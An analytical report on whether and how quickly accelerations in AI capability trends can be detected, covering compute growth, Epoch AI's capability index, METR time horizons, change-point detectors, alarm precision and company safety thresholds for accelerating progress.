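In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. A later addendum gave a doubling time of about two years for the period before 2012. If both figures are right, the trend broke around 2012, from about 0.5 doublings a year to 3.5.

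Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) repeated the count with 123 systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They found that compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months from then until 2022. They also found a separate group of very large models that began in late 2015. These models used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others, but their compute doubled only about every ten months. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or doubling every five to six months.

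A doubling time of six months means two doublings a year, so about half of the claimed acceleration remained: (2.0 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 50%. The later counts include the years OpenAI had studied as well as new ones, so the 50% partly reflects a correction of the original estimate, not only how well the acceleration lasted. OpenAI's series was short, contained only the largest runs and ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that used an unusual amount of computation for its time.

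The break was real, but the estimate of its size was too inaccurate for forecasting. Doubling every 3.4 months implies growth by a factor of about 200,000 over five years, compared with about 1,000 for doubling every six months.

### The 2024 break in the ECI

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. In the same analysis, it reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

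Epoch AI's list of scores shows how the pace varied between record-setting models. The last row of the table adds Epoch AI's September 2026 score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra.

| From | To | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| GLaM, December 2021 (109.0) | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 (127.3) | 7.9 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 (118.6) | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 (127.3) | 4.2 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 (125.8) | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 (127.3) | 1.4 |
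| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 (127.3) | o1, December 2024 (142.3) | 21.8 |
| o1, December 2024 (142.3) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (154.0) | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (154.0) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (167) | 16.4 |

The burst in 2024 looks partly like a one-time jump, because progress slowed from 21.8 to 12.7 points a year after o1. But if reasoning models had brought only a jump, progress would have returned to about 8 points a year and the best score would have reached 156 by September 2026. At 15 points a year, it would have reached 168. The actual score of 167 is strong evidence that the slope changed too.

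The last row is the cleanest test of persistence, because almost all of it lies after the data that Epoch AI used to find the break. Its pace of 16.4 points a year gives a persistence of 120%, measured against the estimated rise from 8 to 15 points a year. But the index has since changed. GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 in Epoch AI's earlier list and 153.5 in the version that Jaffe and Sherburn used in October 2026. If Gemini 3 Pro's score rose by the same amount, the pace was 14.6 points a year and the persistence 94%. Epoch AI's later estimate, with data to 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. By any of these figures, far more of this acceleration lasted than of the acceleration in chip prices after 1994, about a quarter of which remained.

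The old slope is much less certain than the new one. It falls from 7.9 to 1.4 points a year when the starting point moves from GLaM, an early Google model, to GPT-4. Epoch AI urges caution with ECI values from before 2023, and even GPT-4's value has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. Two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart differ by four points, which is half a year of progress at 7.9 points a year. Leaving out the uncertain early data makes the acceleration look larger, because the best score hardly moved in the year after GPT-4, so the sparse early data leave the size of the break in doubt more than its existence.

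### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

A difference between two average slopes does not show that a forecaster could have used the break to make better predictions. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this by comparing how well eight curves predicted data not yet used to fit them. It used four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

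| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and slope |
| Piecewise line | One or two segments | BIC decides whether the slope broke |
| Log-augmented | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$ | Acceleration set by the exponent *p* |
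| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. It first fitted all eight to an initial stretch of data with at least four or five points, ending in June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for METR, and predicted everything that came later. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again after each. Each time, it measured the typical error on the next AI model alone and on all models within the next 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The main forecast horizon was six months.

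Epoch AI repeated the test on four versions of each series. One contained only record-setting models, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing a straight line to the next one. Without the straight line, several releases in quick succession can look like faster progress. Epoch AI also checked whether a different curve ranked first after removing single observations or blocks of 10% of the daily values.

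All four versions showed strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. The reasoning split, which predicted best, showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as other models'. Several of the steadily accelerating curves predicted individual series nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

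A fit with two straight lines predicts a faster but constant pace, while the quadratic, exponential and hyperbolic curves predict that the pace keeps rising. ECI data up to September 2026 fit the constant pace better so far, since they show a rise of 14 to 16 points a year, close to the pace Epoch AI had already measured in 2025.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's rules may explain this, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real acceleration.

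The agreement among three of the four series is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the ECI draws on some of the same benchmarks as the mathematics index and all the series largely measure the same models. The winning curve also benefits from sorting models into reasoning and non-reasoning. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to and did not know that this distinction would matter. The comparison is therefore better evidence that a break occurred than that anyone could have forecast it.

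### METR's time horizons as a natural test

METR's series allows a simpler test, because METR suspected an acceleration early and many models have come out since. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that it might have shortened to four months in 2024.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes on METR's January 2026 scale. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later. With doubling times of seven months (213 days) and four months (122 days), the predictions for it are

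$$60 \times 2^{273/213} = 146 \text{ minutes}, \qquad 60 \times 2^{273/122} = 283 \text{ minutes}$$

METR measured 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The table shows the same calculation for other models, in minutes. The last two estimates come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and were made after METR's March 2026 correction.

| Model | Released | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate |
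|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 | 80 | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 102 | 152 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 146 | 283 | 320 (170 to 729) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 154 | 312 | about 360 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 185 | 428 | about 720 (300 to 3,960) |

All five estimates are above both predictions, so they are closer to the faster one. The March correction lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would bring Claude Opus 4.5's estimate down to 256 minutes, which is still much closer to the faster prediction (283) than to the slower one (146).

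The result was less clear at the time. On the scale METR used when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, the model's time horizon was 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 minutes, and doubling every seven months from there predicted 136 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is inside the interval. An observer in December 2025 could not have ruled out the old trend from this one model. METR's larger task suite, which appeared a month later, narrowed the interval enough to rule it out.

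The result also depends on the starting model. If the test starts from o3's 121 minutes, the two rates predict 249 and 427 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The actual 320 minutes implies a doubling time of 5.2 months, about midway between the two rates. The starting model matters less over the longer period to Claude Opus 4.6, where the doubling time is 3.2 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.8 months from o3.

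But the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that even its enlarged suite was nearly saturated by February 2026. METR tested how much other reasonable choices would change the estimate. The next table converts those changes into doubling times since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that model's estimate stays at 60 minutes.

| Change to the analysis | Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time |
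|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 hours | 3.2 months |
| Only tasks that are not public | 7.2 hours | 4.0 months |
| Lowest of the reasonable alternative curves | 7.8 hours | 3.8 months |
| Correction for errors in task lengths, best guess | 8.4 hours | 3.7 months |
| Correction for errors in task lengths, extreme case | 4.8 hours | 5.0 months |

The correction for errors in task lengths is needed because the longest estimates are likely to be too high, which makes models that succeed on those tasks seem more capable than they are. METR's best guess is that the time horizons of the best models should be cut by about 30% to account for this, but it can't rule out any cut from 0% to 60%.

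None of these changes alone lowers the time horizon to the 3.1 hours that the seven-month trend would require. Applying the cuts for public tasks, alternative curves and the best guess for task lengths together would give 3.3 hours, but that probably overcorrects, because the cuts are likely to overlap. METR found that reasonable choices generally kept the result inside the published interval, whose lower end is five hours.

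METR's later results also point to the faster trend. By 8 May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, when seven-month doubling predicted about 4 hours and four-month doubling about 12. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that, on the longer suite Kinniment and colleagues used in November, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, that is far above the 6 hours that seven-month doubling predicts for September 2026 and also above the 24 hours that four-month doubling predicts. This comparison is rough because the suite changed.

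The faster trend has therefore held up, but its exact rate is uncertain. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, a doubling time of 3.5 months. The same author warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Could the acceleration come from the measurements?

The ECI and METR's series could both have accelerated because what they measure changed. Suppose models improve by 8 points a year at general tasks and by 16 at tasks that need step-by-step reasoning, and neither rate ever changes. An index that gives reasoning tasks a weight of one quarter rises by 10 points a year. If newer benchmarks raise that weight to three quarters, the index rises by 14 points a year, which is 40% faster.

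The ECI is more complicated than a weighted average, but it has the same weakness. Benchmark designers look for tasks that separate the best current models, and since 2024 many new benchmarks have tested mathematics, coding and reasoning over many steps, which are strengths of reasoning models. The later data cannot rule out this shift as the explanation for the acceleration, because an index with the new mix of benchmarks would keep rising at the faster rate. A long series with a fixed set of tasks that have little to do with the strengths of reasoning models would be better evidence. WeirdML comes closest of Epoch AI's four series and shows no acceleration, but its early record is too short to settle the question.

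Part of the apparent acceleration in METR's series in 2024 may be another artefact. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so steady progress would look faster while models were passing through that range. This can't explain the later growth, because o1 had already reached a time horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024. If the flat stretch in difficulty had caused the whole acceleration, growth should have slowed after that, but the time horizon rose from 60 minutes to several hours within a year, even after METR's largest single correction.

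Developers may also train models for the kinds of tasks that appear in benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that the three accelerating series concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer automatically. That makes these tasks well suited to reinforcement learning. A few such tasks can strongly affect a result. On the four RE-Bench tasks that its predecessor had not mastered, Claude Opus 4.6 raised success rates from 0–50% to 86–100%. These tasks are public, which is why its time horizon falls so much when public tasks are excluded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR thinks the gain probably reflects real skill at optimisation problems.

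Progress on work that is harder to check may have been slower. METR's November update included tasks that need judgment, and Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's data on its own research work show a much slower rise than METR's trend would predict. That comparison covers only June to October 2026 and measures the length of tasks completed with 80% success. It gives good reason to doubt that the measured pace applies to ordinary work, but it is weak evidence on whether progress on the benchmarks sped up in 2024.

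The evidence for a lasting acceleration is therefore good for coding, mathematics and similar tasks, but much weaker for AI ability in general, because the data series that cover other kinds of work are short.

### A second acceleration since late 2025?

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal study dates another break to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out. A separate, fixed model wrote all the code, so the test measured only how well models choose and interpret experiments. The study's main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time a human expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time a model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

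The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break (interval 6.6 to 54) and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0). The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3. This measure clearly passed the F scan.

The second measure, the quality of the final result, did not pass the test (*F* = 7.2, *p* = 0.12), and a single doubling time of 14.6 months fits the whole period from 2023. The two measures can differ because results improve more slowly as an experiment goes on. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and 100% after 40. A model whose score is always about 5% higher than the expert's reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours. Its result is only 5% better, but its compute multiplier is 2. As models approach expert level, small gains in quality can therefore produce large gains in the multiplier, which could explain some of the acceleration.

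No later data exist yet to judge whether the break has lasted. Eleven of the 17 models in the trend were released at or after the break, over about nine months, but Jaffe and Sherburn used all of them to find it. The nearest substitute is their check without the two newest models, in which the scan still found a break in 82% of resampled data sets, with a typical doubling time of 3.0 months. The result therefore does not depend on those two models, but the check is not a forecast of new ones.

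New releases should make the answer clear fairly soon. Six more months would raise the multiplier from Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3 to 9.2 at the faster rate, but only to 3.1 at the old rate. The measured acceleration will probably shrink somewhat even if the break is real.

METR makes a broader claim, estimating that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the interval as 1.3 to 3 times. A single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no change in slope afterwards, could explain the data from public models alone. The evidence for a lasting change of pace depends on models that Anthropic has not released, so outsiders can't check it against the public record.

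The highest ECI score across all developers has not risen at double the earlier pace. If it had risen 30 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 in November 2025, it would have reached about 178 by September 2026, 11 points above GPT-6 Astra's score. Anthropic may still have sped up internally. The ECI record includes only models that Epoch AI can score, and it can keep rising at the old pace while one company catches up with the others or holds back its best models.

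## How quickly and how reliably can a new AI acceleration be detected?

Ho and colleagues built a detector for accelerations in AI progress and tested it on simulated data. It detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but raised a false alarm in 38% of cases without an acceleration. Record-setting AI models are less common in reality than in the simulation, and a reliable alarm would more likely take nine to eighteen months.

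### An artificial history with a known break

The test creates an imaginary history of AI in which the researchers know exactly when progress sped up. Ho and colleagues describe it with these example settings:

1. Six hundred models appear between 2020 and 2030. Their capabilities rise along a straight line by 0.35 units a year, with random noise of 0.05 units. At the start of 2027, the pace doubles.
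2. Thirty benchmarks cover the same period. Their difficulty rises at the old pace throughout.
3. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation keeps only scores between 5% and 95%.
4. The researchers hide the true capabilities and estimate them from the scores, using the method behind the ECI.
5. They fit a line with one break, mainly to the best models, and let the computer choose the break date. The alarm sounds if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a threshold, such as 2.

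The rule uses only the ratio of the two slopes and ignores its uncertainty. A ratio of 2.1 triggers the alarm whether the later slope is fitted to two models or to twenty.

### Delays and false alarms in the simulation

When noise was moderate and all models accelerated, the detector found a doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made the delay 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

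The effect of noise is close to what theory predicts. Suppose the observer already knows the old line and the break date. If *m* models appear per year, each with independent noise *σ*, the standard error of the new slope after *T* years is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{T^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{3}{m}}$$

To keep this error constant when the noise is eight times as large, *T* has to grow by a factor of 8^(2/3), or 4.0. The agreement depends on the kind of noise. In the simulation, each model deviates from a fixed line independently of the previous one. If shocks accumulated, as they do in the technology cost data, eight times the noise would make the delay 64 times as long.

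Ho and colleagues were surprised that the size of the acceleration mattered so little. The detector found a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one. By the reasoning above, it should have found the fourfold acceleration in about half the time it needed for the twofold one, and the eightfold acceleration in about a quarter. One likely reason for the small difference is that any detector needs a few new models before it can estimate a slope. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) reports a similar minimum delay in general statistical simulations, where the delay fell quickly as the change grew and then levelled off. Very fast progress may also carry models past the available benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues' simulation discards scores above 95%.

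The false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend using an alarm only as a reason to investigate further. They report the delay but not a hit rate. Some of the quick detections may also have been luck, since a method with frequent false alarms will sometimes raise an alarm just after a real break by chance.

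A footnote in the paper refers to an appendix for details of the false-alarm test, but the appendix does not contain them, so it is unclear whether 38% is the share of simulated histories with at least one false alarm or the share of individual looks that produced one. If 38% were the rate for each look at AI data, four independent looks would produce at least one false alarm 85% of the time.

The simulation settings are also inconsistent. The main text describes accelerations of 2x, 4x and 8x, while the appendix lists 2.5x and 5x. The printed formula for capabilities includes noise before the break but none after it. If the program followed that formula, the simulated breaks were easier to detect than real ones.

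### The 2024 acceleration just missed the threshold

Ho and colleagues also ran the detector on real data from 2023 onwards. It placed a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. They report a ratio of 1.95, slightly below their threshold of 2, so the detector would not have flagged an acceleration that has now lasted about two years. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7.

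The near miss shows why a rule meant to catch doublings needs a threshold below 2. If progress exactly doubles, the measured ratio is about as likely to fall below 2 as above it, however much data the observer collects.

This run does not measure the detection delay, because the data extended more than a year beyond the break. The published capability estimates suggest that a backtest would not have found the break within three months. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which set records in May and June 2024, scored 0.10 and 0.14 units above the previous record-holder, Claude 3 Opus. The first large jump came in September, five months after the estimated break, when o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.35 units, equal to a year of progress at the old pace.

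### Real data are sparser and less independent

The simulated total of 60 models a year is realistic, since Ho and colleagues had 179 real models, most of them from 2023 or later. But the detector relies mainly on models that set records. With the example settings, roughly a fifth of the simulated models would set one, or about 11 a year. Among the notable real models that Ho and colleagues list, only eight set a record in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, about one every three and a half months. An observer would therefore often see at most one new record in the two to three months that the simulated detector needed.

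The simulation also has seven years of steady progress before the break, while the main analysis of real data had only about 15 months. A short baseline makes the old slope uncertain, which makes the ratio uncertain too.

The simulated detector also has an advantage because the same equation generates the scores and recovers capabilities from them. Real models have particular strengths that a single capability number can't describe. Claude models tend to do better than the equation predicts on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If evaluators adopt several new programming benchmarks at once, a developer that specialises in programming can seem to have sped up.

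Errors can also be shared by many models. The METR suite has about 230 tasks, but METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says they come from only about 80 families of similar tasks. If four models have independent errors, averaging them halves the typical error. If half of the error variance is common to all four, averaging reduces the typical error by only 21%. A wrong difficulty estimate for a new benchmark also creates a shared error, because it shifts the estimates for all recent models in the same direction.

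A real acceleration may also be gradual. If the pace of progress suddenly doubles, then after three months capabilities are ahead of the old trend by three months of normal progress. If the pace instead rises steadily and takes a year to double, the same lead takes eight and a half months to build. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of curve to METR's results, including a straight line and two that allow acceleration, and argues that the data are not enough to determine which is right.

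Testing time adds a further delay, since Ho and colleagues include a model only once it has results on at least four benchmarks.

### Fewer false alarms, longer delays

Suppose a record-setting model appears every three months and capability normally rises by two points in that time. Each score has an independent random error of two points, and the observer knows the old pace and the date of the possible break. The table shows how the threshold affects the detector's performance at a single look.

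| Time since possible break | False alarms, threshold 2 | Doublings found, threshold 2 | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Doublings found at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | 50% | 2.6 | 26% |
| 6 months | 1.3% | 50% | 1.7 | 72% |
| 9 months | 0.01% | 50% | 1.4 | 98% |
| 12 months | almost none | 50% | 1.3 | over 99% |

A fixed threshold of 2 is too low at first and too high later. A better rule starts with a high threshold and lowers it as the slope estimate becomes more precise. Even this rule takes nine months to detect nearly all doublings while keeping false alarms at 5%. If the errors were twice as large, it would take about 15 months.

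These figures are optimistic because a real observer has to estimate the old slope and search for the break date. Both steps add false alarms, which helps explain why the false-alarm rate in Ho and colleagues' simulation was so much higher.

If shocks accumulate, detection takes longer still. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the classical approximation for the delay of a cumulative-sum rule:

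$$\text{looks needed} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

Here *α* is the false-alarm rate per look and *D* is the information each look provides about the change. For a normally distributed series, *D* is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. In the example, a doubling adds two points per release. If the random shocks also have a standard deviation of two points, the shift is one standard deviation and *D* is 0.5. A false-alarm rate of 5% per look then gives a delay of about six releases, or 18 months. Cutting the rate to 1% raises the delay to about 28 months.

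According to the same source, halving the time between looks halves the detection delay, provided each look still gives as much information. This has limited use for AI, because retesting an existing model reduces measurement error but adds no information about the pace of later progress.

Recent experiments in other fields show the same trade-off. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested detectors on groups of AI agents whose environment changed during training. A more sensitive setting found the change earlier but produced many more false alarms beforehand. A longer data window reduced the false alarms but increased the delay. In one experiment, a simple detector gave no false alarms but found the change in only one of three runs.

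### The slope ratio applied to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has used a version of this detector on its own models. Its system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an internal index based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Anthropic fitted two lines to its record-setting models and tried a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on the break. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the lowest ratio came from a break at Claude Opus 4.5, where the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year.

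The range is wide because few models come after the break. With the latest break date, the new slope depends on two scores from models released about two months apart. An error of two points in either score would change that slope by 12 points a year. Anthropic acknowledges that the error bars for Mythos Preview are large, because few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a capable model precisely. The size of the acceleration also varied considerably when Anthropic changed the data or the method.

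Anthropic ran a kind of backtest by refitting the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a trend break when it came out. That is the right way to estimate the false-alarm rate, but the system card does not report one.

Claude Opus 4.7, the next model after Mythos Preview, did not continue the acceleration. By Anthropic's figures, quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the same trend, within the normal error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size. That would make the lead a jump in level for one unusually large model, not evidence that all of Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster.

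The slope ratio did not change, however, because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview and the rule counts only models that set records. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did not advance the frontier either, according to Anthropic (2026). A rule like this can raise an alarm because of one exceptional model and then exclude every weaker model that follows, even if those models are back on the old trend.

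Correctly detecting an acceleration would not identify its cause. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could trace came from human research, not from AI systems speeding up their own development. It could not publish the details of that research, so outsiders can check the slope of the trend more easily than Anthropic's explanation for it.

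## What do these hit and false-alarm rates imply for monitoring AI?

Most alarms from a detector like the one Ho and colleagues built would be false, because real accelerations are rare and the detector often sounds without one. Suppose the chance of a real acceleration is 10% and the detector catches 90% of them. With their simulations' average false-alarm rate of 38%, only about one alarm in five would indicate a real acceleration. Such an alarm is enough to justify closer measurement, but seldom a disruptive response such as a pause in development.

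### How often an alarm is right

Imagine 1,000 separate periods, 100 of which contain a real acceleration. The detector sounds in 90 of those 100 and, at a false-alarm rate of 38%, in 342 of the other 900. So 90 of its 432 alarms are right, or 21%. In general, the alarm precision is

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

Here *p* is the chance of a real acceleration before checking the detector (the prior), *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The simulated false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, which gives a precision from 42% down to 16%. The 90% hit rate is an assumption, but it has little effect on precision. Catching every real acceleration would raise precision only from 21% to 23%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 34%.

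| Prior | Precision, 38% false alarms | Precision, 14% false alarms | Precision, 5% false alarms | Chance of an acceleration if the detector is silent (38%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9% | 21% | 43% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 21% | 42% | 67% | 1.8% |
| 25% | 44% | 68% | 86% | 5% |
| 50% | 70% | 87% | 95% | 14% |

How much an alarm should be trusted depends as much on the prior probability of a break as on the detector, and there is little evidence for estimating that prior. The ECI had one clear break in the nearly five years up to September 2026, or about 10% per half-year, but this rate is based on a single event. Forecasters gave lower probabilities. Globaia, a website that charts AI data, reports that in August 2026 even the most bullish of six forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's findings that November.

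The absence of an alarm is as reassuring as the last column suggests only once a real acceleration would have had time to show. In the previous section's example with 5% false alarms per look, the detector found only 26% of doublings after three months, so having no alarm by then lowers a 10% prior only to 8%. The same prior falls to 3% after six months without an alarm and to 0.2% after nine.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI in November 2026, about two months after GPT-6 Astra reached 167, according to Globaia's chart. At the usual 15 points a year, the record would have risen by 2.5 points in that time. It rose 2.8 times as fast, which would trigger a rule with a threshold of twice the usual rate. If each score has a random error of two points, chance alone would trigger that rule 19% of the time over such a short period, and a real doubling would trigger it half the time.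 If the prior probability of a real doubling is 10%, the alarm has a 23% chance of being right. Some of the gain may also come from refitting the index, since GPT-4 is listed at 122 on the same chart, down from 125.8 in Epoch AI's earlier list.

### Repeated looks and second opinions

If monthly checks were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, an observer would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm a year.

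Keeping the total false-alarm rate for the year at 5% would require a rate of 0.43% per look. In the same example, this would reduce the share of doublings detected at the six-month look from 72% to 35%.

The 46% figure overstates the chance of a false alarm in real monitoring, because each look reuses most of the data from the one before. If every look tests all the data since a fixed starting date, and the same amount of new data arrives each month, the chance of a false alarm during a year is about one in five. AI records arrive less than once a month, so many monthly looks have no new record to test. However, refitting the index can change old scores and set off an alarm even without a new model.

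Overlap also makes repeated alarms less informative. If a detector raises an alarm in March and another in April, based on data from nearly the same models, the second alarm adds almost no new evidence.

The same problem affects a second index. If two detectors each have a 90% hit rate and a 38% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, precision rises from 21% when one sounds to 38% when both do. But if the second detector repeats 80% of the first one's false alarms and 95% of its hits, precision rises only to 24%.

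Ho and colleagues found that their index predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an *R*² of 0.85, and they treat METR's early estimate of an acceleration in 2024 (1.75-fold) as consistent with their own (1.95-fold). The high correlation mostly reflects real progress that both measures pick up, so it does not show how much of their error they share. They certainly share some, because METR's results feed into the ECI. Ho and colleagues also point out that even within one index, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without adding any questions.

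### When an uncertain alarm justifies a response

Whether to act on a 21% chance depends on what the mistakes cost. Let *q* be the probability that the acceleration is real, *C*_F the cost of responding to a false alarm, and *C*_M the harm that a response would have prevented if the acceleration was real. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*C*_F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *qC*_M. Responding is better when

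$$q > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

The numbers in the next table are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm prevented if it is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra evaluations | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Pause in development | 100 | 200 | 33% |

A 21% chance that an acceleration is real justifies the evaluations but not the pause. Suppose the evaluations confirm 90% of real accelerations and wrongly confirm 10% of false alarms, and their errors are independent of the detector's. A positive result then raises the probability from 21% to 70%, which justifies the pause, and a negative one lowers it to 3%. The evaluations are valuable mainly because their results determine whether a pause is worthwhile. However, waiting for the results delays the pause, and a later pause prevents less harm. A real acceleration may also fade by itself, as most of the one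 in chip prices did after 2001, which would further reduce the harm a pause could prevent.

Under this rule, with a 10% prior and a 38% false-alarm rate, an alarm changes the decision about pausing only if a miss is between about 4 and 56 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who puts the ratio at 100 should pause even without an alarm, and someone who puts it at 2 should ignore the alarm. A better detector would widen this range, but it would not settle their disagreement.

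### Thresholds based on the pace of progress

AI companies have already written acceleration into their safety policies, but they define it differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these policies. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number. OpenAI's highest threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's test is met if the company observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant AI contributions, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

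"Twice the rate" means two years of normal progress in one year. This is different from researchers being twice as productive, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its results.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, published in July 2026, under which a company crosses the threshold when its models improve at least five times as fast as a baseline trend for at least three months:

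$$r_n = \frac{C_n - C_{n-1}}{t_n - t_{n-1}}, \qquad \frac{r_n}{r_0} \ge 5, \qquad t_n - t_{n-1} \ge 3 \text{ months}$$

*C* is the ECI score of the company's best model, *t* is its release date and *r*₀ is the baseline. If two record-setting models come out less than three months apart, the comparison uses an earlier record-setting model instead. The proposal uses the ECI because METR's task suite was close to saturation by May 2026.

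The baseline has to come from a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. A baseline that moved forward with the data would rise along with the pace of progress and hide the acceleration. Suppose the pace rises by 50% every year. An observer who compares each year with the previous one always finds a ratio of 1.5 and never raises an alarm, even though progress after four years is about five times as fast as at the start.

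When the baseline is fixed, the result depends heavily on the period chosen for it. Anterola and colleagues applied their rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read off a chart in Anthropic's system card. The model scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year. The pace between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been 16.4, so the ratio was 2.7 and Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. But Epoch AI's record rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024, and with a baseline that slow, the ratio would have been 5.4. The two indexes are not directly comparable, but the example shows how much a few early models can affect the result.

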